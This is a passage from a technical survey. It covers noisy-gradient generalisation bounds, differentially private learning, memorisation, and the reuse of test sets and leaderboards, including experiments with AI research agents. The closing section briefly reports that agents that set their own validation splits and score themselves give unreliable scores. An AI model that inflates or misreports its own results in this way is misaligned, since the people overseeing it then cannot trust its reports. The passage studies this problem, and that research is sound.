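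This usually leaves little room for noise in a large model. If the loss has curvature 1 in every direction and the model has a million parameters, noise over 10,000 steps raises the final loss by σ² × 5 × 10⁹. To keep this increase below 0.01, σ must be below about 0.0000014. A flatter loss allows more noise. Neu and colleagues find that for one pass with small batches and the usual step size of order 1/√n, their bound under global smoothness does not shrink as n grows. With steps of order 1/n, the bound shrinks at the slow rate n^(−1/3). Larger batches also improve the bound up to a point, although in practice models trained with larger batches often generalise worse.

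Fixed noise can't adapt to the region of parameter space that training has reached. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) lets the size and shape of the noise depend on past parameters, batches and gradients, but not on the current gradient or anything later. For example, running averages of past gradients, like Adam's, could be used to add more noise in the proof along directions where those gradients were small.

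Given the earlier updates, each step's noise is still normally distributed with a known covariance, so the comparison in line 1 of the stability argument still works. The mutual information is harder to handle because it requires a comparison with a reference process that has no access to the training data. This process generally can't use the covariance that the actual training history produced, so Partohaghighi's bound includes an extra term for the mismatch between the two covariances.

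A small mismatch in variance can greatly weaken the bound in high dimensions. If the actual variance is 10% above the reference in one coordinate, the KL divergence is only 0.0023. With the same mismatch in a million coordinates, it is about 2,300 at every step, which would make the bound useless. The mismatch disappears if the covariance is fixed in advance, public, or computed from information that the reference process also has.

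Virtual noise bounds the average gap of ordinary SGD, but it doesn't make SGD stable, and Partohaghighi does not attempt to prove uniform stability. The noise exists only in the proof, so the user receives the original parameters w rather than the noisy w̃. Those parameters can reveal individual examples, or even contain a copy of the training set in their last digits. An analyst could use them to overfit even when the average gap is small, so later adaptive choices are protected only if the algorithm actually adds noise.

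Real noise has the opposite drawback. Neu and colleagues note that it hurts the algorithm's performance and makes it underfit the training data.

### Where information-theoretic bounds fail

A predictor can reveal much about its training set and still generalise well. Haghifam and colleagues construct a convex problem in which gradient descent has a generalisation gap of order 1/√n, but the bounds based on mutual information and conditional mutual information do not shrink as n grows.

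Each example in their problem is a long string of fair coin flips, one for each parameter. The number of parameters is so large that some coordinates are zero in every training example, much like the switches that are off throughout the sample in Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example. The loss has three parts:

- A quadratic penalty on w applies only to coordinates where the example has a 1.
- A very small linear term gives those coordinates a slight push.
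- The largest positive coordinate of w adds its own value to the loss.

The penalty keeps the parameter near zero on coordinates with at least one 1 in the data. The all-zero coordinates have no penalty, and the third part of the loss moves each of them by exactly one step size η. The final parameters thus show which coordinates were zero in every example. That pattern identifies almost perfectly which member of each pair entered the training set, so the conditional mutual information is of order n, its maximum. However, the parameter vector has length of only order 1/√n, and these movements increase the loss only slightly.

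Adding Gaussian noise to the final parameters in the proof doesn't help. With n = 100, the construction has about 2 × 10³⁴ parameters, and gradient descent moves about 15,000 of them by 0.00045. To hide this pattern, the noise in each coordinate must be at least comparable to 0.00045. But noise of only about 10⁻¹⁷ per coordinate already has a total length close to 1 and changes the loss by a constant amount. No noise level avoids both problems, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data distribution.

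Haghifam and colleagues prove similar failures for several refinements of mutual information and for PAC-Bayes bounds, which compare the output distribution with one chosen before seeing the data. Refining mutual information helps more in binary classification, where conditional mutual information succeeds in cases where ordinary mutual information fails. Their result concerns noise of equal size in every direction, so it doesn't rule out a proof that fits the noise to the problem. Bassily and colleagues' uniform stability bound for non-smooth convex losses already gives the right rate here.

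## What the noise costs in accuracy

The cost of adding noise during training is easiest to see after splitting the excess risk of the final parameters w into three parts:

- The **optimisation error** is the amount by which the algorithm would miss the lowest possible training loss even without noise.
- The **generalisation gap** is R(w) − R_S(w), as before.
- The **noise damage** is the extra training loss that the noise causes.

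On average, the excess risk is at most the sum of the optimisation error, the noise damage and the generalisation gap. The first two add up to the difference between R_S(w) and the lowest possible training loss, and the generalisation gap is the difference between R(w) and R_S(w). The sum is therefore R(w) minus the lowest training loss. This is on average at least as large as the excess risk, because the lowest training loss is on average no higher than the lowest population risk.

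### The best noise level in one convex problem

Suppose the data are 50,000 points in 100 dimensions, all in the ball of radius 1/2 around the origin, and we want the point w in that ball with the smallest average distance to new data. The loss ‖w − z‖ on a data point z is convex and lies between 0 and 1, but it has a kink at w = z, so the stability bounds for smooth losses don't apply. We run full-batch noisy gradient descent from the origin for T = 10,000 steps of size η = 0.005, project w back into the ball after every step, and return the average of all the values of w.

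With L = 1 and a starting distance of at most r = 1/2, the earlier bounds give:

- an optimisation error of r²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2 = 0.005
- a generalisation gap of ηL√T/(nσ) = 0.00001/σ
- noise damage of dσ²/(2η) = 10,000σ²

| Noise per update (σ) | Optimisation error | Generalisation gap | Noise damage | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0002 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.0004 | 0.055 |
| 0.0008 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.0064 | 0.024 |
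| 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.040 | 0.050 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.250 | 0.257 |

Doubling the noise halves the bound on the gap but quadruples the damage to accuracy. The sum of the two is smallest at σ ≈ 0.0008, where the bound is twice the damage. In 10,000 dimensions, the best σ falls to 0.00017 and the sum rises to 0.093.

This noise level gives the best guarantee, but not necessarily the lowest actual risk. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality implies that the mean of the possible noisy outputs has a risk no higher than their average risk, so accuracy alone is never a reason to release a noisy output. If we could average the noise away, the result would satisfy the same bound of 0.024 on the excess risk but would no longer be private.

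### The optimal private rate

With this method, tuning both the number of steps and the noise gives an excess risk of order d^(1/4)/√n. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization with Optimal Rates* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) improves on this by not relying on the noise for generalisation. For smooth convex losses, we can compare two runs on neighbouring datasets that use the same batches and the same noise, so the noise cancels. The average of the parameters is then uniformly stable with γ of about L²ηT/n at any noise level, including zero, so the noise only has to be large enough for privacy.

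Let M be the radius of the allowed region. With step size η = M/(L√T) and the noise that (ε, δ_p)-differential privacy requires, the three bounds become:

- optimisation error: ML/√T
- generalisation gap: ML√T/n
- noise damage: 8ML·√T·d·ln(1/δ_p)/(ε²n²)

More steps reduce the optimisation error and increase the other two. The best T is of order n or ε²n²/(d·ln(1/δ_p)), whichever is smaller, and the excess risk is then of order

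ML · [ 1/√n + √(d·ln(1/δ_p))/(εn) ].

The 1/√n term is the error from learning from only n examples, and no algorithm, private or not, can avoid it on every problem of this kind. The other term is the error from the noise added for privacy. Hiding one example takes noise of order L/(εn) in each coordinate, up to logarithmic factors, so the noise vector across all d coordinates has length of order √d·L/(εn), up to the same factors.

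The privacy term is also unavoidable, apart from the logarithm. A 2014 result shows that on some datasets no private algorithm can bring the training loss closer to its minimum than order √d/(εn). Bassily and colleagues extend this limit to new data by showing that a private learner with smaller excess risk on every population could be used to beat the 2014 limit. The learner would run on n examples drawn with replacement from any given dataset. That dataset is then the population, so the learner's population risk is its average loss on the dataset. Each original example almost always appears only a few times in the draw, so the procedure is still private, with somewhat weaker parameters.

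Privacy adds little excess risk when d·ln(1/δ_p) is well below ε²n. With n = 50,000, ε = 1, δ_p = 10⁻¹⁰ and M = L = 1, and ignoring constant factors, the sampling term is 0.0045. For 100 parameters the privacy term is 0.001, which raises the total by about a fifth. For a million parameters it is 0.096, more than 20 times the sampling term. The two terms are equal at about 2,200 parameters. The proved bound is ten times the larger term. For a million parameters that is 0.96, barely better than the excess risk of at most 1 guaranteed by returning the centre of the region without using the data.

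*Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) shows how to reach the optimal rate with a number of gradient computations that grows only linearly with n. The noise can also be added once instead of at every step. Objective perturbation adds a random linear term and a penalty on large parameters to the training objective, then minimises the result. Bassily and colleagues prove that it achieves the same rate for a narrower class of losses. The penalty makes the minimiser stable and limits how far the random term can move it.

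### When the number of parameters matters less

The √d factor arises because the algorithm adds noise in every direction, so it loses less accuracy if fewer directions matter. If all gradients lie in a known subspace of 100 dimensions, the algorithm needs noise only there, and a model with a million parameters loses only as much accuracy as one with 100. The subspace has to come from public knowledge, because finding it in the private data also weakens the privacy guarantee.

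The shape of the allowed region can also reduce the excess risk. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2021) considers a limit on the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, as in lasso regression. For sufficiently smooth losses, the optimal excess risk is then of order √(ln d/n) + (ln d/(εn))^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. With a million parameters and the other values unchanged, this is about 0.02 instead of 0.10. Without the extra smoothness, the √d/(εn) term returns.

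The most common remedy is to pretrain a model on public data and use the private data only for the last stage of training. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) uses a public image model that turns each picture into 1,280 features. A linear layer that uses these features to sort pictures into five classes has only about 6,400 weights, and the privacy term for that many weights is 0.008.

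In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), a differentially private algorithm uses the private data to decide how much of each public dataset to include in pretraining. On 14 medical-image tasks, choosing the mixture privately at ε = 1 worked about as well as choosing it without privacy. On emails from the company Enron, using private data to choose the mixture helped more than saving it for the final stage.

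### Problems that no private learner can solve

More data can make up for the noise in convex problems, but no amount of data is enough for some other problems. Suppose a papaya is tasty exactly when its softness, a real number, is at least some unknown threshold. Without privacy, the newcomer can learn this easily by setting the threshold at the lowest softness of any tasty papaya in the sample. With n = 10,000, the error is then below 0.0003 with probability at least 95%.

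Alon, Livni and colleagues (2018), in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*, prove that no differentially private algorithm can learn thresholds on an infinite domain, if δ_p is small enough for the guarantee to be meaningful. The argument has four steps:

1. If there are enough possible softness values, Ramsey's theorem guarantees a large subset on which the learner behaves simply. The probability that it labels a new papaya tasty depends, almost exactly, only on how many training papayas are less soft.
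2. An accurate learner must raise this probability from at most 1/3 to at least 2/3 somewhere along the n training papayas. At one of them, it therefore jumps by at least order 1/n.
3. If we move that papaya anywhere between its two neighbours, the jump moves with it. The learner's output distribution therefore reveals where the papaya is.
4. Privacy requires the output distributions for all these positions to be close to one another. This is possible only if there are not too many positions.

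For N possible values, the learner needs at least on the order of log* N examples, where log* N is the number of times the base-2 logarithm must be applied to N to reach 1 or less. log* N grows without limit, but extremely slowly. For numbers stored in 64 bits it is only 5, so the theorem places little restriction on learning thresholds on a computer.

The **Littlestone dimension** determines which other classes have this problem. Suppose a questioner asks for the labels of points one at a time, choosing each point based on the earlier answers. The dimension is the largest number of questions for which some plan leaves every possible sequence of answers consistent with a hypothesis in the class.

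Suppose softness is a whole number from 1 to 7, so that there are eight possible thresholds, including one that makes no papaya tasty. The first question is whether a papaya of softness 4 is tasty. If it is, the second question is about softness 2, and otherwise it is about softness 6. A third question, about an odd number, then determines the threshold. All eight sequences of answers are possible, and no fourth question could have two possible answers, so the dimension is 3. If softness can be any real number, there is always another value to ask about between any two, so the dimension is infinite. The VC dimension is 1 in both cases.

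Alon and colleagues show that every class with infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily long lists of thresholds, and so has no private learner. Bun, Livni and Moran (2020), in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction*, prove the converse, so a class is privately learnable exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. The dimension of a finite class is at most the base-2 logarithm of its size, so it is at most 256 for the papaya rectangles, each stored as four 64-bit numbers. Straight-line boundaries in the real plane have infinite dimension, but they are still privately learnable if we assume that the data lie some distance from the boundary.

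The 2020 proof needed a number of examples doubly exponential in the dimension D. In October 2026, *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan) reduced this to order D·log D. Its method is a version of the exponential mechanism whose list of candidates depends on the data. A candidate can disappear when one example changes, which would reveal that example. The mechanism therefore gives a bonus to simpler candidates, so that it rarely picks one that a single deletion could remove.

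For example, suppose the candidates are the subspaces spanned by some of the training vectors, and a candidate's score is the number of training vectors it contains. With ε = 1 and δ_p = 10⁻¹⁰, a subspace needs about 51 more vectors to make up for each extra dimension.

Moran and Yan's formula gives about 19,000 examples, ignoring constant factors, for D = 64, an error of 0.1, the same privacy parameters and a failure probability of 5%. Thresholds on 64-bit numbers have this dimension and need about 30 examples without privacy. Specialised private methods for thresholds need far fewer than 19,000, because their requirement grows roughly with log* N. *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning* (Dharangutte and Sanyal, 2026) shows that even the VC and Littlestone dimensions together don't determine the sample size. It constructs pairs of classes that agree in both dimensions but differ in private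 sample size. One class in each pair combines several threshold problems on separate parts of the domain, and the extra examples that privacy requires for each problem add up.

These limits apply to differential privacy, not to generalisation under adaptive choice, since thresholds on the real line still have a robustly generalising learner.

### Memorising rare cases

Even a class with a private learner may be one on which privacy costs accuracy. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that the best possible accuracy can require a learner to memorise individual labels. The argument has four premises:

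1. Natural data consist of many small groups, such as pictures of one bird species from one angle. Their frequencies have a long tail, so the rare groups together make up a substantial share of the data.
2. The learner doesn't know in advance how frequent each group is.
3. The learner can't predict the label of some rare groups without having seen an example from them.
4. Fitting one example from a group improves predictions on the rest of that group.

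Suppose a group appears exactly once among n training examples. Fitting its label lowers the error by about 1/n if the group's true frequency is about 1/n, but has almost no benefit if the group is far rarer. The learner can't distinguish these cases from a single appearance, so it has to fit both kinds of group to get the benefit.

By Feldman's theorem, each label the learner fails to fit in a group that appears only once in the training data adds τ to the expected error, where τ is the expected frequency of such a group. In the numerical example, there are 50,000 groups and n = 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the ith most common group is proportional to 1/i. Then τ is about 0.47/n, and about 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. A learner that guesses their labels at random from ten classes gets nine tenths of them wrong, which adds about 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9,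 or 7 percentage points, to the expected error. The best achievable error is about 15%.

Feldman defines the memorisation of a training example as the probability that the learner predicts the example's label correctly when trained with it, minus that probability when trained without it. The average memorisation over the training set equals the expected generalisation gap under the 0-1 loss, and both are 1/2 for the papaya memoriser.

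Differential privacy limits this quantity. If a learner would guess an example's label correctly with probability 10% without training on that example, then under pure privacy with ε = 1, training on it can raise the probability to at most 27%. The learner in the numerical example must therefore lose about 6 percentage points of accuracy. At ε = 8 the limit is above 99.9%, so privacy hardly restricts memorisation of a single label.

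Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested these predictions on image datasets by estimating memorisation for individual examples. The memorised examples were mislabelled pictures, outliers and correctly labelled but unusual pictures. Removing them from the training set significantly lowered accuracy. They also found many pairs of similar, unusual pictures, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training picture made the model much less accurate on the test picture. Carlini and colleagues found that the pictures a private model gets wrong are mostly outliers or unusual cases. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the tests to language tasks.

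One objection comes from experiments by Arpit and colleagues, in which some forms of regularisation made networks worse at fitting random labels with little effect on their accuracy on real data. Feldman replies that almost all of these networks still fitted their real training labels nearly perfectly while their test accuracy was at most 78%, so they were still memorising. In the two cases where the fit was worse, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit random labels.

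*SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation, points out that many memorised examples have no significant effect on any test example. This is compatible with the theory's claim, which is only that the learner can't tell in advance which ones are useless. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) raises two more serious doubts. It is unclear how far the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets, and memorising wrong labels can do harm when there are many of them. Feldman's result for noisy labels does assume that the observed label is more likely to be right than any other.

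The third premise seems the most open to change. Whether a model can classify a rare bird by learning from other birds depends on how it represents pictures, and good public pretraining may let it do so without memorising any private example. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features, which would make memorisation more valuable than in Feldman's theory.

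### Measured accuracy of private models

Private image classifiers improved sharply in 2022. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (2022) reports 83.8% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 0.5 and δ_p = 8 × 10⁻⁷. The gains came from larger models, more computation and more pretraining data. Mokhtari and colleagues credit the same work with using larger batches and other changes to training to raise accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small everyday pictures, from 50.8% to 79.7%.

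These methods work less reliably on medical images, where privacy matters more. Mokhtari and colleagues trained classifiers on 35,126 retinal photographs to grade diabetic eye disease. The table gives areas under the ROC curve, where random guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100.

| Trained weights | Public pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
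| Whole network, about 36 million | None | 55.5 | 56.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| Whole network, about 36 million | ImageNet | 69.3 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| Last layer only, about 6,400 | LAION-2B (web images) | 63.4 | 66.5 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

With ImageNet pretraining, training the whole network privately lowers accuracy by 14 points at ε = 1 but only 3 at ε = 8. Accuracy drops less when only the last layer is trained, as the convex theory suggests, but that model is less accurate even without privacy. The best non-private system in the comparison scores 95.1, so the choice of model can affect accuracy more than the noise does. The non-private runs had to stop early because they overfitted, while the private runs showed no overfitting.

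*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with one billion parameters, pretrained entirely with differential privacy. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ_p ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). The closest non-private comparison is Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size but was trained on different data with a newer recipe.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
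| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-E, school science | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA, social situations | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA, factual recall | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues report that the private model performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The accuracy gap is largest on factual recall, where many answers probably depend on rare passages. This fits the long-tail argument, but differences in data and training could also contribute.

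Sinha and colleagues also prompted the model with 50-token extracts from about a million training passages. It never reproduced the next 50 tokens, even approximately, whereas every non-private Gemma model they tested sometimes did. The guarantee is weaker for repeated text because each copy counts as a separate example, and some documents appear up to seven times in the training data.

VaultGemma's training used very large batches, of about 518,000 sequences each, to keep the noise from overwhelming the gradient. Even with a billion parameters, the noise in the averaged gradient has a total length of only about 4% of the clipping limit. Batches this large require a lot of computation, and training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 specialised chips.

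A privacy budget and a small generalisation gap require different amounts of noise, so none of these losses is the accuracy given up for generalisation alone. For full-batch training with δ_p = 10⁻⁵, the stability argument for noisy updates bounds the average gap by 0.10 at ε = 1 and 0.72 at ε = 8. In the 100-dimensional example, the best noise level for the guarantee corresponds to ε ≈ 0.12, which is stricter than any budget in the tables.

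## Whether reused test sets mislead in practice

Adding noise to test scores makes them less precise, which is worthwhile only if exact scores mislead people who reuse a test set. In theory they can, since the majority-vote attack raises the test score by ten percentage points with 1,000 submissions. But researchers compared image classifiers on the same two test sets for almost a decade, and later checks found little sign that this had misled them.

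### Fresh copies of old test sets

One way to check an old test set is to build a new one by the same procedure and score existing models on both. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) did this for CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell by 4% to 10%, with smaller drops for newer models. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) covered both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

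For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the originals came from, and two of the researchers labelled them under the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered 10,000 photographs from the website Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals, and paid crowd workers to check the labels. The fall in accuracy from the old test set to the new one has three parts:

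- The **adaptivity gap** is the amount by which reuse has inflated the score on the old test set.
- The **distribution gap** is the accuracy lost because the new images come from a slightly different population.
- The sampling error of the new test set is only about one percentage point.

| Test set | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
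| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4 | 95.5 | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 85.2 | 23 | 24 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6 | 73.1 | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Every model lost accuracy on the new test sets, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet loss equals about five years of progress. But the models' ranking barely changed, so anyone who had used the old test sets to choose between models would have chosen well, though they would have expected too high an accuracy.

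Recht and colleagues argue that most of the fall in accuracy is due to a distribution gap. Newer models have been through more rounds of tuning on the same images, so overfitting through reuse should have hurt them most. Instead, a one-point lead on the old test set became a lead of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues also reproduced the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images.

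The widening differences between models are weaker evidence than they look, because they widen in percentage points but not as ratios of error rates. The best CIFAR-10 model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while the random-features model's less than doubled, from 14.4% to 26.9%. An adaptivity gap of the same size for every model would also leave the ranking unchanged. So reuse probably did not produce the apparent progress, but it may have slightly inflated all the scores.

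### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle competitions make it easier to isolate the adaptivity gap, because the organisers split one test set into two parts. One part determines the public scores shown during the competition, and the other stays hidden until the end and determines the final ranking. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared scores on the two parts in more than one hundred competitions. According to Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, the comparison showed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

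Some competitions are exceptions. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a competition on Higgs boson data, with nearly 2,000 participants, in which the team that led the public leaderboard finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. That score had a sharp peak that did not appear on the private data. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) identifies other competitions where public and private scores differ a lot on average. *MLE-bench* (2024), a benchmark that enters AI agents in past Kaggle competitions, uses the private leaderboards because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

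### Why reuse may do so little damage

Reused test sets may cause little overfitting because competing models make mostly the same predictions. Mania and colleagues proved in 2019 that bounds on overfitting are tighter when models agree on most examples. If two models disagree on 5% of 10,000 test images, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of at most 0.22 percentage points. For two coin-flip classifiers, which disagree on about half of the images, it is 0.71 points. An analyst who picks the best of several similar models therefore gains less from chance. If this explanation is right, competitions with more varied submissions should show more overfitting.

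Arora and Zhang suggested in 2021 that successful models have short descriptions. If a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test set can rebuild a model from a few words, the model can't depend on much more information from the test set than those words contain. The counting argument for short feedback then bounds how much the model can have overfit. One can test this by asking someone who has never seen the test scores to rebuild the model from such a description.

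Blum and Hardt point instead to how researchers respond to scores. If researchers ignore small differences and react only when a result clearly beats the previous best, most of the information in the scores never influences the next model. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, also cite Hardt's 2026 book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* for this explanation. If it is right, telling researchers only whether each model had beaten the record would hardly slow progress.

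### How accurate the Ladder is

The Ladder, described earlier, turns this habit into a leaderboard algorithm. It changes the displayed score only when a submission improves on it by more than a fixed step size, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that step.

Suppose the step size is 0.05 and a contestant submits spam filters with error rates of 0.31, 0.27 and 0.24. The Ladder rounds the first to the nearest 0.05 and displays 0.30. It still displays 0.30 after the second, because 0.27 is not more than 0.05 below 0.30, so the contestant can't tell whether the second filter was slightly better or much worse. The third error rate, 0.24, is more than 0.05 below 0.30, so the Ladder rounds it and displays 0.25.

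The Ladder only has to keep the displayed error rate close to the lowest true error rate among all submissions so far. This is easier than answering every query accurately, so the lower bound of order √k on the number of examples does not apply.

A smaller step makes the display more precise but allows more updates. With step size a, describing the feedback from k submissions takes about (log k)/a bits, so by the counting argument the total error is of order a + √(log k/(an)). The best step size is therefore about (log k/n)^(1/3), which gives an error of the same order. For 1,000 submissions and 10,000 labels, this is about 0.09, ignoring constants. No leaderboard can have an error below order √(log k/n), or about 0.026, even if contestants fix all their submissions in advance. Hardt's later "shaky" version of the Ladder, which adds noise, reduces the error from order n^(−1/3) to order n^(−2/5),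 up to logarithmic factors.

Blum and Hardt also scored the real submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality competition with a version of the Ladder that needs no tuning. The resulting leaderboard was very close to Kaggle's own, and the differences were not statistically significant. There had been little overfitting to prevent, so this test shows only that the Ladder does not disrupt a normal competition.

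The Ladder's guarantee assumes that each contestant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* finds that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one person controls. Blum and Hardt propose running one Ladder for each place on the leaderboard instead of one for each contestant. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that contestants can still severely overfit a Ladder leaderboard when the sample is small.

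### Leaderboards with many criteria

Language-model benchmarks often report a separate score for each task, and users can weight the tasks as they like. Suppose three models have these error rates on two tasks:

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

If the models arrive in this order, a leaderboard that ranks by the average doesn't need to release anything about C. But C is the best model for a user who cares only about task 2, so a leaderboard that lets users weight the tasks freely has to report C's score.

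Allouah and Duchi study how large a test set must be for the leaderboard to report the best score so far accurately under every weighting of the criteria. For any fixed number of criteria, the required size still grows like log k, where k is the number of submissions. If the number of criteria is of order log k, the required size grows like √k, as it does for arbitrary adaptive queries. For a million submissions, log k is about 14 and √k is 1,000. Between these two cases, the extra test data needed to handle adaptivity grows exponentially with the number of criteria.

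The proof constructs a series of submissions, each of which clearly beats all earlier ones under some weighting. When a user asks for that weighting, the leaderboard must report the new submission's score. An analyst can hide a query in each submission and read the answer from the reported score, so releasing only clear improvements no longer keeps any of these answers from the analyst. With 36 criteria, Allouah and Duchi construct 4,096 such submissions. Naming the winner without its score doesn't solve the problem, because the analyst can recover the answer by binary search.

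Restricting the weightings does help. If users can compare models on only one criterion at a time, then with ten criteria and a margin of 0.05, there can be at most 200 clear improvements after the first submission. Allouah and Duchi also propose a Frontier Ladder, which uses noisy threshold tests, as Thresholdout does, to check whether a submission clearly improves on earlier ones under any permitted weighting. It also adds Gaussian noise to the scores it releases.

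#### Attacks on four benchmarks

Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved copies of four language-model benchmarks. They submitted routers, which send each question to one of two existing models. Nearly all of these routers chose at random. They kept the routers whose released scores looked good and combined them by majority vote into one final router.

They compared two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the leaderboard released a router's average only if it set a new record. With task profiles, it released all of a router's task scores unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on at least one. The attacker made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the others. The score gap in the table is the 90th percentile, over 250 trials, of the largest difference between the best released score and the best score on held-out questions. A false winner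 is a final router that ranks first on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Reused questions | Score gap, task profiles | Score gap, single score | False winners, task profiles | False winners, single score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HELM Capabilities | 5 | 1,064 | 6.4 points | 3.9 points | 93% | 56% |
| LiveBench | 6 | 204 | 10.5 points | 7.2 points | 88% | 76% |
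| HELM Lite | 10 | 2,721 | 4.6 points | 2.0 points | 99% | 1% |
| Open LLM | 6 | 1,278 | 11.9 points | 3.5 points | 100% | 61% |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. HELM Lite shows most clearly why task profiles help the attacker. The leaderboard released the profiles of about 13,000 random routers per trial, but only two random routers set a new record for average score across all 250 trials. An attacker who saw only a single score therefore had almost nothing to combine.

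A single score was still unsafe on the other three benchmarks. Unlike the Ladder, this leaderboard released every new record, however small the improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required an improvement of more than 0.5 points on HELM Capabilities, the share of false winners fell to 8% with a single score and 67% with task profiles. Larger margins reduced this share further but could also hide real improvements.

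These attacks used thousands of random submissions against fairly small test sets, which is not how people normally develop models. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes the same problem. Finding out would require tracing which comparisons guided later models and checking whether the gains persist on fresh questions.

### Automated research agents

AI agents that do machine-learning research can query a validation set hundreds of times without supervision. They also make it easier to test explanations of why reuse does so little damage, because a researcher can start a new agent with no memory of earlier scores.

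Bertran and colleagues gave agents built on the model Claude Opus eight tasks, including predicting income from census data, classifying images and training a language model. An "explorer" agent repeatedly changed its training code and saw the validation score of each new model. Another agent then condensed the explorer's method into a note of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A "reproducer" agent received only the note and the training data and tried to match the explorer's result.

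With either length of note, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result at 38 of the 41 points where the explorer set a new record. Without a note, it did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the notes carried useful information. In a separate language-modelling run, performance held up with 16 tokens but dropped sharply with 8.

The 5% tolerance is fairly generous. For an image classifier with 94% accuracy it is 4.7 percentage points, so moderate overfitting could go undetected. The formal guarantee is also loose, with a margin of about 20 points for a 32-token note, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples. The more direct evidence is that the explorers' validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight tasks.

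Bertran and colleagues also repeated the tasks with one bit of feedback per submission, so the explorer learned only whether it had beaten its best result so far. On all eight tasks, these explorers matched or slightly exceeded the holdout performance of those that saw full scores. This supports Blum and Hardt's explanation, at least for these agents, because the exact scores contributed little to the search.

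One-bit feedback also gives a useful guarantee. If the experimenter allows at most 50 submissions and 7 records, about 14 million sequences of answers can lead to the seventh record. With 5,000 validation examples, the margin for the model that sets that record is 4.7 points. For the image classifier, a sharper inequality for accuracies far from one half reduces the margin to about 2.5 points. On the five classification tasks, validation and holdout accuracy differed by 0 to 1.9 points.

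#### Overfitting or unreliable scores

In earlier studies of agents on MLE-bench, test performance peaked early and then declined during long runs, which researchers attributed to overfitting. Choosing the final submission by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medal-winning runs by 9 to 13 percentage points.

*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) tested this diagnosis on 30 of the competitions. In the usual setup, agents choose their own validation splits and report their own scores. In the alternative, a separate program fixes the splits once, hides the labels and computes every score. It also sets aside data that it uses only to choose the final submission.

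| Evaluation | Percentile rank after 24 hours | After 72 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents report their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed splits and hidden labels | 71.8 | 76.0 |

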